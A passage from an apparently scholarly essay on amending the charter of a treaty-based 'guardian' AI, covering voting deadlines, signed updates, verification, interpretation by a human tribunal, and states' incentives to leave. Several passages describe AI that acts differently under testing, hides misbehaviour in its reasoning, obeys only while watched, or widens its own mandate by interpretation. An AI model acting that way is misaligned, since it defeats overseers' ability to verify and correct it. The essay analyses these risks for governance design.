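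The length of the deadline would matter in either case. Six sets of amendments have come into force under the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute. A two-year deadline would have stopped three of them and a three-year deadline only one, unless governments had acted faster to meet it. Three years seems a reasonable starting point for a change of purpose. Opponents could still defeat the change by delaying, but the guardian would keep its existing purpose in the meantime.

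Reviews work best when failing to decide has a consequence, and the consequence would be severe under Aarne and Petrie's proposal for chips. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a new set would shut down or fall back to the baseline. Every country that depended on AI would then want an agreement. But any approver could refuse to sign until it got concessions, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller share of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

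Extensions create their own problems. If two of three approvers had to sign an extension, any two could still join forces against the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

For a guardian's core mandate, a better default than a shutdown or a lapse might be for the current limit to continue, or to fall by a set amount unless the members voted to keep it. A shutdown of all AI could paralyse hospitals and power grids over a disagreement, while a lapse would end the guardian's protection. Purposes added later could instead expire after, say, ten years unless the members renewed them, which would make a mistaken extension of the guardian's powers easier to correct.

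Tacit acceptance prevents silent governments from delaying a change, but a Montreal-style vote already does that and can be just as fast. Tacit acceptance might be more useful for questions between the two examples, such as the definition of a training run, if an objection led to a vote. It would be a poor way to add a new purpose. A government that missed a notice has not agreed to let a superintelligent system into its hospitals, and it could not delay compliance afterwards as it can with an ordinary treaty.

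### Building an amendment into a running system

States carry out the treaties they sign through their own regulations and courts, whereas a guardian AI would carry out its charter itself. An amendment would not affect its behaviour until someone changed the system or the text it consulted. The members would then have to verify that its behaviour had changed as they intended.

*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), a working paper by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes AI agents that follow a government's instructions but refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach, consider their possible meanings and consult any tribunal rulings. It would refuse if the risk of a breach were higher than the treaty allowed. Applying the proposal to a guardian is an inference, because these agents would work for individual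 states, whereas a guardian would work for all members.

The agents would treat the treaty's text as a constraint built into their design, even though international law imposes no duties on them, so it must be clear which text they follow. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several complications: some states may reject an amendment, a country may put the treaty into its own law in different words, and versions in different languages may differ in meaning. Human lawyers can work around such discrepancies, but a guardian might enforce them. Its charter would probably need one authoritative text at any time and an effective date for each new version.

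Developers could update an agent by retraining it or by letting it look up the latest agreements in a database. Looking up a new limit would probably be enough for a guardian, and it would be fast. A new purpose might require retraining, because the purpose would affect many of the guardian's judgements. The database would be an obvious target for attackers, since anyone who could alter it could give the guardian new instructions without winning a vote.

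Aarne and Petrie's chips would reduce this danger by accepting an update only if the required states had signed it cryptographically. A guardian could similarly accept a new limit only after 129 of the 193 members had signed it with their own keys. The vote would then change the system directly, without waiting for national regulations. Serial numbers could expose conflicting versions, and the system could refuse to return to an older one. But the signatures would prove only that the members had approved a particular file, not that the guardian understood it as they did.

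Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several checks on their agents. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered an approved model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They could also measure a data centre's energy use to detect hidden computations, or compare the agent's legal decisions with those of a separately certified AI.

These checks are limited because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. When researchers penalised models for revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI can reflect on whether an action is legal and refuse it if it is not. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider current systems too unreliable for their proposal, but argue that governments could eventually accept an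 agent whose decisions had satisfied them all in extensive tests, even if they could not follow its reasoning. That standard seems too weak for a guardian, because a superintelligent system that disagreed with an amendment might obey it only while its overseers were testing it.

### The guardian as expert and interpreter

A guardian would probably know more about dangerous AI than any panel of human experts like the panels that advise the Montreal Protocol's parties, so the authority might come to depend on its assessments. This would create a conflict of interest, because a lower computing limit would hold other AI systems further behind the guardian, even if the guardian's evidence for the change was sound.

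People might also be unable to tell good advice from merely persuasive advice. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a common training method, which rewards answers that people prefer, can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Having several AIs debate the evidence would not fully solve this, since models in such debates often abandon correct answers under the influence of other models. The authority would need human experts with their own laboratories and data, and should perhaps require them to confirm the guardian's main findings before a vote.

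Finke points out that governments might see needing approval to relax a limit, even from a council of human experts, as a loss of sovereignty, because the council could weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction differently than they would. One alternative is to ask the council only whether researchers have solved specific problems that the governments chose in advance. A charter could likewise restrict a guardian to factual questions, such as how much computation a new training method saves, and leave the choice of limit to the members.

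The guardian could get around the amendment procedure more directly by interpreting its own charter. If it decided that "dangerous AI" included research papers about AI, its mandate would grow without a vote. International law offers little protection against this. Maas and Olasunkanmi explain that when a treaty has two possible readings and only one lets it have its proper effect, interpreters should choose that one. A guardian whose purpose was protection could use this principle to justify one extension of its powers after another.

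Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend that a treaty define its key terms precisely and give a human tribunal the final word on its meaning. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance as well as on real incidents. They acknowledge that the tribunal might drift away from what the states intended. A guardian's charter could also require it to choose the narrower reading of its powers until the tribunal has decided. The guardian might then fail to act against a new threat in time, so the tribunal would have to be able to rule within hours.

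Later practice can help to establish what a treaty means, so an agent that takes it into account is vulnerable to forged evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. They suggest that the agents' own record of compliance, which could run to hundreds of thousands of decisions a year for each agent, might protect the treaty's meaning from such manipulation. This would be risky for a guardian, because it could set its own precedents, and each unchallenged extension of its powers would support the next. Its charter should therefore exclude the guardian's conduct as evidence of what the charter means.

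### Dissent without exit

In an ordinary treaty, a state's threat to leave may restrain the majority. Aarne and Petrie's model of rival AI powers helps explain why this protection would disappear under a guardian. They assign a value of 1 to staying in an agreement, *W* to winning an AI race, and 0 to both losing the race and catastrophe, a simplification they admit is unrealistic. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, leaving is worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q*. A state stays as long as this is less than 1.

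If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1, a state has a reason to leave only when its chance of winning is above about 74 per cent. If its chance is 60 per cent, leaving is worth 0.81. An amendment that reduced the value of staying below 0.81 would drive the state out, and the other members would have to take that into account. A worldwide guardian would stop any rival project, reducing the state's chance of winning to zero. Leaving would then be worth nothing, so the state would stay however badly the amendment treated it, and its continued membership would no longer be evidence that it consented.

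In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, states able to make chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without the special processor. A guardian charter would need other protections for dissenters. It could let states refuse purposes added later, such as help with treating non-infectious diseases, if their refusal would not endanger anyone else. States could not refuse the ban on dangerous AI or measures against pandemics, so for those the charter would have to protect dissenters through its amendment rule, with a high threshold for new powers and a list of basic freedoms that no majority could remove.
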